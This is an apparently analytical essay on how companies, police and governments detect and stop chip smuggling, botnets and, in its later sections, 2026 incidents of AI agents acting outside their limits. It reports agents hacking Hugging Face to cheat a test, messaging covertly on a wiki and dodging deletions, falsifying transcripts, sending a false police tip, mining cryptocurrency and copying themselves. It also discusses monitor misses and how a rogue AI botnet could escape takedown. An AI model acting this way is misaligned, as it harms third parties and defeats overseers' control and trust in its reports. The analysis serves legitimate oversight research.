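Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents a year. Tighter rules explain part of the rise, because they gave Chinese buyers more reason to use the black market. But enforcement also made smuggled chips expensive. Epoch thinks they may have sold for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A similar mark-up would seriously hurt a rogue AI that had to cover its own costs. If it earned 10% more than its rent, a 20% rent increase would make it lose money. A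 response can therefore keep an operation small without finding all of it.

### With nobody to arrest

| Operation | Size | How long it ran | Who noticed | What prompted action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | $3.5 million of computing | 8 months | Two cloud providers | Unpaid bills, odd usage | Suspended accounts; prison four years after he stopped |
| Malaysian mining | RM4.57 billion of electricity, 13,827 sites | Since 2020 | TNB, members of the public | Stolen power | 75,000 machines seized, but losses of RM700 million a year |
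| Hsu (Gatekeeper) | $160 million of chips, including attempts | 8 months | Commerce Department | Unlicensed exports | About $50 million of chips reached China; guilty plea |
| Alleged server scheme | $2.5 billion of servers ordered | About 2 years | Manufacturer, Commerce Department | Audit and inspection | At least $510 million reached China; one guilty plea |
| Megaspeed (suspected) | About 50,000 chips | Unclear | Commerce Department | Suspicious activity | "No sell" list; no charges by November 2026 |

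These cases might make a response to a rogue AI look more likely than it would be. They all involved human offenders, and an AI can't be sent to prison as Parks could. In each case, someone also had a strong reason to act, because a company was owed money or a government cared where the chips went. With a rogue AI, there might be no one to prosecute, no unpaid bill and no established government policy to enforce.

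Having nobody to prosecute is less of an obstacle to stopping an operation than it seems, though it matters more for keeping the operation stopped. Parks's mining had been over for 32 months when the authorities arrested him, and in Kuantan the machines lost power although nobody was arrested. Closing an account, cutting a cable, seizing a server and refusing a sale all work just as well against an AI, and nobody has to know that an AI is involved. That is useful because an agent that Alibaba was training has already started mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

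An arrest also removes the organiser, may deter others and often reveals past activity, and these effects would be hard to replace. Epoch assumes a fairly high detection rate for smuggling because catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier deals. Investigators could learn some of this from an AI's machines and payment records if they kept them, but they couldn't offer the AI a shorter sentence in exchange for naming its partners.

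People also make mistakes that an AI might not. Parks bragged on YouTube and bought a Mercedes. The smugglers needed warehouses, lorries and workers to peel off labels, and an undercover agent could watch them do it. An AI that rented its chips would need none of this, but one that owned them would need human helpers, whom the police could arrest.

An unpaid bill prompted the response in most of the cloud cases. The providers questioned Parks because he owed them money, and Malaysia's inspectors were looking for stolen power. Both cases are therefore relevant to an AI that steals, but hardly relevant to one that pays for what it uses.

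State interest is harder to judge, because governments might care far more about a rogue AI than about bitcoin. They can also change their minds. Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China on the same day that prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, and The Wire China points out that many of the chips in that case were H200s. The government was moving to allow some exports of a chip it had treated as a national security threat. A government that decided rogue AIs were tolerable, or useful, could lose interest in stopping them just as fast.

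The routine response by whoever owns the machines or supplies the power carries over best to rogue AI, provided that the AI costs them money. But Parks twice came back within a day, and an AI would have no reason to give up after eight months as he did.

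## Botnets that were known for years before anyone stopped them

Cloud providers and electricity companies pursued thieves because they were losing money. The owner of a device in a botnet loses almost nothing, and the people who want the software removed don't own the devices it runs on. This makes botnets the closest precedent for an AI that spreads over household devices.

An infected device typically contacts a command server, a computer that the criminals control, and waits for instructions. The criminals may use the devices for a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Or they may run a residential proxy service, which rents out the devices' internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary home. Police and firms can get the devices cleaned one by one, but in most takedowns they only seize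 the command servers, which cuts the criminals off from every device at once.

### Conficker after its operators lost control

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had only just fixed, and a third of all machines still lacked the fix two months later. According to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), each infected machine tried to contact 250 newly generated web addresses every day. The operators could send orders by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block all 250.

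In late January 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a working group to do that. Conficker had done very little by then, but its rapid growth alarmed them. The group mostly succeeded, but two slips in March let the operators update some infected machines to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could pass updates directly between machines. In April the operators used it to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100 a copy, and nearly a million people bought it. The police then stepped up their efforts and in 2011 arrested several people linked to the scheme.

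A year after the working group took control of the addresses, Conficker was still on well over six million systems, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*.

Asghari and colleagues used this situation to measure how fast people cleaned up infected machines. The working group had pointed the seized addresses at its own servers, which logged every infected machine that contacted them for instructions. The researchers analysed these logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year after its peak, halving about every 18 months. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 15 years to fall to a thousand.

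Several governments, including those of Germany, Japan and Australia, had backed national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. People involved in the German and Dutch centres said they had passed on the Conficker data, so the providers may have decided that a botnet with no operator wasn't worth the cost of calling customers. Two North American providers that did notify customers said some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

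Ignoring these machines was probably a mistake, because a machine left with one infection was an easy target for the next. About 15% of the internet addresses in GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6% on a stricter day-by-day comparison.

Detection and recognition were close to perfect in this case. The providers could tell which customers had the worm and could have acted, but many seem to have decided not to. Finland was an exception. It had consistently low infection rates and, from 2005, a national system for notifying customers. It is hard to tell how much the system helped, because richer countries with less pirated software generally had fewer infections anyway.

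### What internet providers achieved against Mirai

Mirai, which infected routers, cameras and similar devices, was much harder to ignore. In 2016 its operators attacked Sony's PlayStation Network and also hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Amazon, PayPal and Twitter went offline for many people in the United States and parts of Europe, and Sony estimated it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to Engadget. Mirai's source code became public, so other criminals could make their own versions.

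Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that more than 87% of the infected internet addresses belonged to household broadband networks. They then worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers to test what a provider could do about the infections.

The provider acted when a customer's address appeared on a daily list of infected machines from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, without waiting for a customer to complain or for another attack like the one on Dyn. It then quarantined the customer's connection, so that only 41 websites worked, including online banking, webmail and a forum for elderly people. Any other page led to a notice explaining the infection. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done to fix it, but they lost this option if they were quarantined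 repeatedly.

The study covered 220 customers, some of them in a randomised trial. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers had removed the infection. Emailing customers the same advice had no measurable effect compared with sending nothing. But 58% to 74% of customers who got no notice also lost the infection, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai. Quarantine therefore cut the share still infected to 8%, from 26% to 42% without notice.

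It worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem and ran antivirus software on a PC to clean an infected camera. Only 5% of the customers who had removed Mirai were reinfected in the next five months. The researchers couldn't explain the low rate, since vulnerable devices in their laboratory were reinfected within minutes.

This is the best evidence that a routine response can clear infected household devices quickly, but the provider used it on few of them. The researchers' monitoring network detected about 150 infected addresses a day among the provider's broadband customers, and the Shadowserver list contained only about a tenth of those. The provider never quarantined business or mobile customers, or customers of its cheaper brand. Çetin and colleagues doubt that quarantine will spread, because internet providers have weak incentives to use it. Quarantining a paying customer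 annoys them and leads to support calls, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders whose websites would otherwise be attacked.

### Quiet botnets lasted longest

The botnet behind 911 S5, a residential proxy service, ran from 2014 to July 2022. The U.S. Justice Department alleges that YunHe Wang, a Chinese national, and others infected millions of home computers, partly by hiding the malware in free programs for private browsing. The infected computers had more than 19 million IP addresses. Wang allegedly earned about $99 million by selling access to these addresses, mostly to criminals who wanted their internet traffic to look like it came from ordinary homes.

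American officials estimate that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came through these addresses, at a cost of more than $5.9 billion. But each claim appeared to come from a plausible home address, so the benefits office that received it had no obvious reason to suspect a botnet.

911 S5 had a public website by 2016, according to Krebs on Security (2022), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, which described the service in detail in July 2022. The service shut down later that month after disclosing a breach of its own systems. Police arrested Wang in May 2024, 22 months after the shutdown, which helped stop someone from rebuilding the service under a new name. Investigators in the United States, Singapore, Thailand and Germany seized 23 web domains and over 70 servers belonging to the old and new versions.

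Other proxy botnets survived for years. SocksEscort lasted 16 years and infected 360,000 routers and other devices in 163 countries before American and European police shut it down in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Popa ran on millions of TV boxes for about four years. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in June 2026 security firms linked it to NetNut, a proxy service owned by a Nasdaq-listed Israeli company. The FBI seized NetNut's website two weeks later. That would be a fast response to the publicity, but the FBI had probably started work well before.

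The largest of these networks by number of devices was exposed by one security researcher's report, which the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) passed to the police. The police found at least 17 million infected devices and 200 servers in the Netherlands controlling them. They seized several of the servers from a hosting company, which then took the botnet offline itself, according to the NCSC (2026).

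Dutch officials didn't name the botnet, but NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026) identified it as Asocks, which Anti-Abuse describes as a seller of residential proxies. A security company had published related research in April 2024. If NL Times identified the botnet correctly, outsiders knew about at least part of the operation for two years before a hosting company in a country with a capable police force shut it down.

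In the most recent case, the malware was already in the product when people bought it. Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had built a backdoor called XCPE into more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes and sold criminals access to them. In the autumn of 2026, Google took legal action against the command servers and barred Videostrong from making certified Android devices, a ban no police force could impose. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the operation probably also cut criminals off from more than 10 million other devices.

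But the malware is still on the boxes. It reinstalls itself from a protected part of the device after a restart, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026), so restarting a box, which probably removed many Mirai infections, won't remove this malware.

State-backed hackers use botnets too. Russia's security service ran one called Snake for 20 years. Raptor Train, a Chinese company's botnet of routers and cameras, lasted from 2020 until an American court authorised its takedown in 2024. Uren (2026), in *US Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, calls the American record of disrupting botnets "half decent" and wants many more takedowns.

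### Kimwolf and Aisuru drew a faster response

The Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets were easy to notice. In the third quarter of 2025, Aisuru had an estimated one to four million infected devices and was launching some of the largest DDoS attacks on record, according to *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025). By 2 January 2026, Kimwolf had spread to about two million more systems, many of them cheap TV boxes. It could also infect devices behind a home router, which normally shields them from the rest of the internet.

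Private firms and researchers acted first. Synthient, a security start-up, helped close a weakness that Kimwolf was using to spread, which greatly slowed its growth. Members of an online group linked to the botnet complained that they couldn't find reliable hosting for it. On 28 February, Krebs named a suspect, a 23-year-old from Ottawa.

On 19 March, eleven weeks after Krebs's first report on Kimwolf, American investigators seized domains and servers belonging to Kimwolf, Aisuru and two smaller rivals, while Canadian and German police carried out their own operations. The four botnets had more than three million devices in total, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Police searched the suspect's home the same day and arrested him in May, on charges in Canada and the United States.

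The attacks had given many people a reason to help stop the botnets. Kimwolf alone had issued more than 25,000 attack commands, and some victims lost over $1 million. The targets included the US Defense Department, whose criminal investigators took the case. The suspect had also allegedly harassed the people tracking him, including by swatting (making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home). An AI trying to avoid attention would presumably not harass the people tracking it.

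### How long takedowns last

A takedown can work quickly. NetNut was carrying traffic from about 1.2 million internet addresses an hour when the FBI seized its website. Sixty hours later, the number had fallen by 99.9%, according to *Measuring the NetNut takedown* by Layer3 Intel, which sells data about proxy networks. Layer3 Intel then looked for the same addresses on competing services and found 51% of them there within 14 days.

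That figure doesn't mean that half the botnet changed hands. Internet providers keep reassigning home addresses, so a device that moved to a rival network under a new address wouldn't be counted, and an address that reappeared might belong to a different household. A device may also have been on two networks all along.

Other evidence also suggests that the business moves elsewhere after a takedown. In January 2026 Google disrupted another large proxy network, IPIDEA. According to AIMultiple, Synthient's founder told Krebs that NetNut became much more popular afterwards. Google and the FBI took down NetNut in July, and in the autumn Google found that the XCPE operators had been installing NetNut's software on their TV boxes. Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026) reports Google's warning that one-off takedowns won't solve the problem, because the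 groups quickly find new ways to install their malware.

The effect of the March operation against Kimwolf and Aisuru is harder to see. Cloudflare, which protects more than a fifth of the web from denial-of-service attacks, counts those above one terabit per second, enough to strain even major internet infrastructure. It stopped about 130 of them in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, just after the takedown (Cloudflare, 2026). The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare says may be a result of the police action.

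That explanation is a bit odd, since the fall began only after a quarter in which attacks had risen sixfold. A separate 21-country operation in April against services that sell DDoS attacks may have mattered more. Some large attacks also don't need a big botnet, because criminals can trick other people's servers into sending the traffic. The third-quarter figure was still nearly twice the first quarter's, and Cloudflare had already seen new botnets of the same kind.

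| Botnet | Size | Time before main action | Who acted, and how | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Over 6 million machines in 2010 | Under 3 months | Industry group took over or blocked web addresses | Nearly a million infected machines in 2014 |
| 911 S5 | 19 million internet addresses | 8 years until it closed; arrest 22 months later | Police in four countries; court-authorised seizures, arrest, sanctions | A relaunch, which police also seized |
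| Popa (NetNut) | Millions of TV boxes | About 4 years | FBI seized the website; Google disabled accounts | Many of its addresses on rival networks |
| Dutch-hosted botnet | 17 million devices | Possibly 2 years after related research | Police seized servers; hosting company closed the rest | No reported clean-up of devices |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others | Over 3 million devices | At least 6 months for Aisuru | US, Canadian and German police; seizure warrants, later an arrest | New botnets within months |
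| XCPE | 1.3 million TV boxes | Years | Google took legal action and banned the maker | Malware still on the boxes |

Mirai doesn't fit in the table because it was a family of botnets with many operators.

### Size, damage or the victim

Size did not decide when people acted against these botnets. The ones with 17 million devices or 19 million addresses lasted much longer than Kimwolf, which had about two million devices. Conficker is the main case in which size did prompt action, but only by companies. The police stepped up their work only after people had paid for fake antivirus software.

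Visible damage explains the timing of the response better, because damage speeds up a response only when people can trace it to the botnet. Kimwolf and Aisuru knocked their targets offline, so victims knew at once that a botnet had hit them. 911 S5 probably did far more financial harm, but that harm was spread across hundreds of thousands of separate frauds.

The victim's identity seems to explain who opened the case. Investigators first focused on 911 S5 because criminals in Ghana and the United States were using it to place fraudulent orders with an online shop for American soldiers and their families. The criminals tried to buy $5.5 million of goods, but card checks and investigators blocked most of the orders. The loss was about $254,000, roughly 1/23,000 of the estimated loss from unemployment fraud. The Defense Department's criminal investigators worked on both 911 S5 and Kimwolf. These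 investigators have a clear duty to protect one particular victim, and nobody had a similar duty to the owners of 19 million home internet addresses.

These are only a few cases, and they exclude any botnets that nobody has discovered. The most conspicuous botnet also attacked the Defense Department, so it is hard to tell whether the amount of damage or the choice of victim prompted the response. Still, the cases fit poorly with Ngo's claim that a response depends on scale, if scale means the number of devices. A rogue AI that ran quietly on two million televisions would resemble 911 S5 more than Kimwolf and might last for years, but it might last only a few months if it used them to attack a military network.

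### Would an AI botnet be easier to stop?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. Several security specialists told Sabin that this was unrealistic. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said such a takeover would be nearly impossible and very expensive because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee objected that the agents would be on a "leash" of models and compute, which he thinks ordinary botnets did not have.

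Ordinary botnets depended on servers that hosting companies could switch off. Wang allegedly controlled 911 S5 through about 150 servers, and rented around 76 of them from American companies. Each server supported about 127,000 home IP addresses, and any of the companies could have switched off its own machines. The Dutch botnet depended on 200 servers in one country. The people around Kimwolf struggled to find a host, so this dependence does sometimes limit a botnet, but for years nobody shut down the servers behind 911 S5.

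An AI would have fewer places to run a botnet from than a human operator does. Command servers can be ordinary computers, while a capable model needs expensive chips that far fewer companies rent out. Suppose a rogue AI runs on eight rented H100s and directs a million hijacked devices, roughly as the botnet researcher Michael Bailey expects. The provider could stop the AI from giving orders by closing its account, but would have little reason to investigate a customer who paid about $192,000 a year on time. Even if the account were closed, the devices would stay infected, as Conficker's did, and another copy of the AI might be able to take them over again.

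If the model runs on the hijacked devices themselves, there is no central point to shut off. Zhou and Freeman warn about this kind of replicator. Seizing servers, the main tool in nearly every case above, would achieve nothing, and the only option left would be to clean or disconnect the devices.

The Mirai experiment gives a rough idea of whether that could work. If 92% of infections disappear in 14 days, about 16.5% of the remaining ones disappear each day. At that rate, a botnet shrinks if it would otherwise take more than about four days to double. With the three-day doubling time used earlier for TV boxes, it would still grow, but it would double only about every two weeks. Reaching two million devices would take more than nine months instead of nine weeks, which would give manufacturers time to fix the flaw it exploits.

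That assumes every infected household goes into quarantine straight away. If providers could identify only a tenth of the infected devices, as with the Shadowserver list, quarantine would barely slow it down. At the rate people removed Conficker, the effect would be too small to notice.

An AI might also be harder to keep out after a manufacturer had fixed one flaw. Bailey told Engadget that Mirai's operators had to adapt the program by hand for each new type of chip, whereas an AI could automate that work. He expects this to change the costs for attackers and defenders more than the kind of attack. He also thinks even a misbehaving agent would struggle against well-secured devices.

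For now an AI can't easily escape both problems. A powerful model probably needs chips that somebody can switch off, and a model that fits on televisions is small and very slow. That could change as small models improve. Quarantine systems, which providers have had little reason to build, would then matter much more than Lee's leash.

Profit is another difference. Gavin Reid, head of security at HUMAN Security, which helped with the XCPE takedown, told Help Net Security that criminals keep these networks going for money, so a takedown works partly by making them less profitable. Lower profits would also hurt an AI that sold proxy access to pay for its chips, but not one that used the devices only to keep itself running.

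## How firms and governments reacted to runaway AI agents in 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke into computers, filled strangers' websites with messages and wrote to the police without anyone telling them to. These incidents are the first direct evidence of who notices an AI acting outside its limits, how long they take and what makes them act. The botnet and stolen-computing cases involved human offenders, so they show how firms and police treat people. The 2026 incidents were not rogue replication, because known companies ran the agents and supplied their computing.

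### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took credentials and copied some private data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents broke in to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

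OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk of the AI evaluator METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, had taken part in the 2024 argument with Ngo. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board in five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

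Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring software that uses AI to flag suspicious activity. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. It had recognised that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but was able to take these steps without knowing which model it was or whose.

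The attack was fading before anyone outside OpenAI knew where it came from. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had dropped a lot by the morning of 12 July. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs, and the rest weren't finding what they were searching for.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. By then it had missed several chances to stop the agents, which OpenAI describes in its technical report:

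- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. The managers who handled the next security incident didn't know about the board, or didn't see why it mattered.
- On 27 June a security alarm went off. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found the agents' message board, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
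- On 4 July the agents generated so much activity that an internal service crashed. Security staff found that the agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

OpenAI failed at a different step each time. In May the information didn't reach the people who needed it, and in June the people who had it decided not to act. In July they acted too narrowly, with a routine repair that got the service working again but left the agents free to carry on.

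An alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems finally led to a shutdown on 19 July, though at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and ten weeks after the first message on the agents' original board.

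Switching everything off took longer still. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and had shut down all known work involving that family of models by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. It then found one more version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. Finding that last version took ten days from the alarm, even though OpenAI owned the computers, the weights and the logs.

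### A warning shot and a lawsuit

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot", Segerie's phrase from 2024. In response, OpenAI at least changed its own procedures by locking away the model's weights, delaying some training runs and expanding its use of a second AI to check agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble.

That monitor now pages staff at any hour about the most severe problems. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end a test automatically when nobody answers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" as a goal, so people still had to decide whether to shut a system down.

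OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff received an alarm in June and let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor. Under that rule, someone has to justify continuing a test, whereas in June someone had to justify stopping it.

Monitors also miss some misbehavior. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were specially designed, so an ordinary misbehaving agent might be easier to catch.

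Governments moved more slowly and dealt with OpenAI rather than its agents. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Casar also objected to the narrow scope of the outside investigation. It mostly covered a single week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate.

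On 16 November, nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit may persuade companies to contain their agents better, but it is too slow to stop an attack that takes a weekend, and there must be someone to sue.

### The wiki moderator who thought it was spam

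While one group of OpenAI's agents was using the company's own systems as a message board, another was using DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone could edit. The second group had permission to read the web for timed research tasks. They began posting links on DseWiki on 24 May and were soon leaving answers there for one another.

The site's volunteer moderator was the first person to notice the agents' posts, on 2 June, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The moderator took the posts for spam and removed them. Two weeks later the agents came back and made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they worked out that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made backup copies with names beginning with Z.

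The activity stopped on 22 June. Nolan reports that people connected to OpenAI had visited the site shortly before. The researchers who later investigated infer from this that the company found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of them. One more burst of edits followed at the start of July.

Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have recognised the "spam" as the work of AI agents until late August, twelve weeks after the moderator saw it. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. The posts came faster than any person could write them and dealt with the kind of questions AI companies use in tests.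 About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

These agents almost openly identified themselves, but the moderator still had no reason to suspect a runaway AI. Deleting the spam was a sensible routine response. It cleared the website for a while, but the moderator had no control over the agents, which then posted elsewhere.

OpenAI had told the public nothing. Reuters' sources said that officials had known for weeks, and that some investigators who wanted to look more widely met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The day after the story appeared, OpenAI published the statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it affected the security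 of other companies. It had treated the wiki as an example of misalignment, meaning that the agents weren't doing what people intended, and said misalignment was traditionally discussed in research papers. It promised a framework for deciding when to disclose such cases.

People found more sites once they knew what to look for. Fortune (2026) reported agent activity on 12 more websites within days, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding others. The wiki episode was discovered because two people went looking, so it isn't safe to assume that the known incidents were the only ones.

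### A false tip and a mining agent

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

The police had received the tip and disposed of it, and their procedure required nothing more. Only Anthropic had the records showing that an AI wrote it. A police force that gets false tips from cranks every week can't be expected to ask whether a program wrote one of them.

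Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

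The suspension was a strong response to a small amount of harm. It affected only Anthropic's own tests, so the company could impose it without asking anyone or cutting off a paying customer. Anthropic had also had a similar problem before. Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026) reports that the company had already admitted that three versions of Claude broke into three organisations' systems during testing, after a configuration mistake gave them internet access.

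Alibaba's case is the closest to cryptojacking. The paper *Let It Flow* describes how the Chinese company's researchers were training an experimental agent called ROME when a firewall on Alibaba's cloud flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside hacker, but the alarms kept coming back, and their timing matched the agent's logs. The agent had been using some of its GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

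The researchers discovered the mining through firewall alarms, not through the cost of the computing. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to catch an AI that mines cryptocurrency to fund itself, because a provider can look for mining traffic even when a customer's bills are paid. The same alarms would not reveal an AI that earned its money by translating documents. The researchers could also check the agent's logs against the alarms, whereas a provider usually can't see what a customer's agent was doing. They responded by adding safety examples to the agent's training, which only someone who controls the model can do.

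### Agents made of text files

All of those agents ran inside large companies. One person can also start an agent on a rented server or a home computer, and that agent could copy itself without moving any model weights.

OpenClaw, an open-source program that became very popular in early 2026, is the best-known example. It carries out tasks by sending requests to a model, often a commercial one, and acting on the answers. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, set out each agent's personality and instructions and distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. The weights of the model Qwen3.5-122B are more than two million times as large. An agent with access to its owner's cloud account could copy itself by uploading the text files to a new server and starting the program there. If the owner isn't paying attention, nobody may be directing the copy.

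If the company behind the model cut such an agent off, the agent could switch to another company's model or an open-weight one. Its host could shut down the server, but to the host the agent would look like any other small web application that sends requests to an AI model, possibly on a free plan.

Some people have deliberately released agents of this kind. Automaton, a project published openly online, is meant to let agents pay for their own hosting and copy themselves. The main reaction seems to have come from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who tried to talk Automaton's creator out of the idea. No hosting company, model developer or public authority is known to have acted against Automaton, or to have shut down an OpenClaw agent for copying itself.

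This fits Scher's doubt that anyone would go to much trouble over harmless AIs, but it is only weak evidence for it. Hosting companies routinely close accounts without announcing it. Many attempts to make agents earn enough to keep running have failed, so some of these agents may have run out of money before anyone had a reason to stop them. Automaton also has a known creator whom the authorities could question if one of its agents caused trouble.

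### Computing, damage and publicity

| Incident | First to notice | Time until the agents were stopped | What prompted the main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | An OpenAI team (message board); Hugging Face (attack) | About 8 weeks from the first internal sighting | Security alarms at both companies |
| German wiki | Volunteer moderator | 20 days from the first sighting, apart from a brief return | Probably OpenAI finding the site |
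| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic, as far as is known | Single act; reported after 2 months | Anthropic's review |
| Alibaba's mining agent | Cloud firewall | Not stated | Repeated security alarms |
| Self-funding agents | Their creators announced them | No known action | None |

The amount of computing the agents used does little to explain how firms and governments reacted. Nobody in these cases acted because an agent had used too many chips or run up too large a bill. The closest case is the crash of 4 July, when the volume of the agents' activity forced OpenAI's security staff to look into it. That fits Ngo's point that an AI becomes easier to detect as it does more work. But the staff dealt with the crash and restarted the tests, so being easier to detect wasn't enough to make them end the tests.

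Damage explains the reactions better than scale does. Hugging Face recorded about 17,000 actions by its attackers, and the agents on the German wiki made about 15,000 edits. The units differ, but the amount of activity was of the same order, and the agents came from the same company. The attack on Hugging Face led to rebuilt servers, a police report, a public announcement and a halt to work on a whole family of models. The wiki edits led to a moderator deleting pages by hand and, probably, a quiet shutdown. The reactions differed because Hugging Face was a company with a security team and had credentials stolen, while hardly anyone used the wiki.

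What the public and politicians heard seems to have depended more on publicity than on whether the agents were still running. OpenAI's agents had left the wiki two months before Reuters wrote about them. The coverage led OpenAI to issue a statement and promise a disclosure framework, and it prompted new demands from members of Congress. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack much faster, one day after making the connection. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long.

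Anthropic's suspension doesn't fit the pattern, because the incidents did little harm and the company reported them itself. By October, though, Anthropic had seen a rival suffer for staying silent and had already had three break-ins of its own. The same false tip in January might have led only to a bug report.

### What an ownerless AI would change

Some specialists object to treating these incidents as AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had trained them to do, in a test environment with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack negligence. They have a point, because the agents were trying to pass a test and none is known to have tried to keep running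 afterward.

These incidents were an easier test of society's response than a rogue AI would be. The attack on Hugging Face faded partly because the agents' runs ended, and a rogue AI's runs would not. The moderator's deletions didn't stop the agents on the wiki, but OpenAI apparently could. The decisive steps after 19 July were blocking the test, locking away the weights, and reading the agents' reasoning to learn what they had done, all of which depended on ownership of the AI. Even those records had to be read with care, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated.

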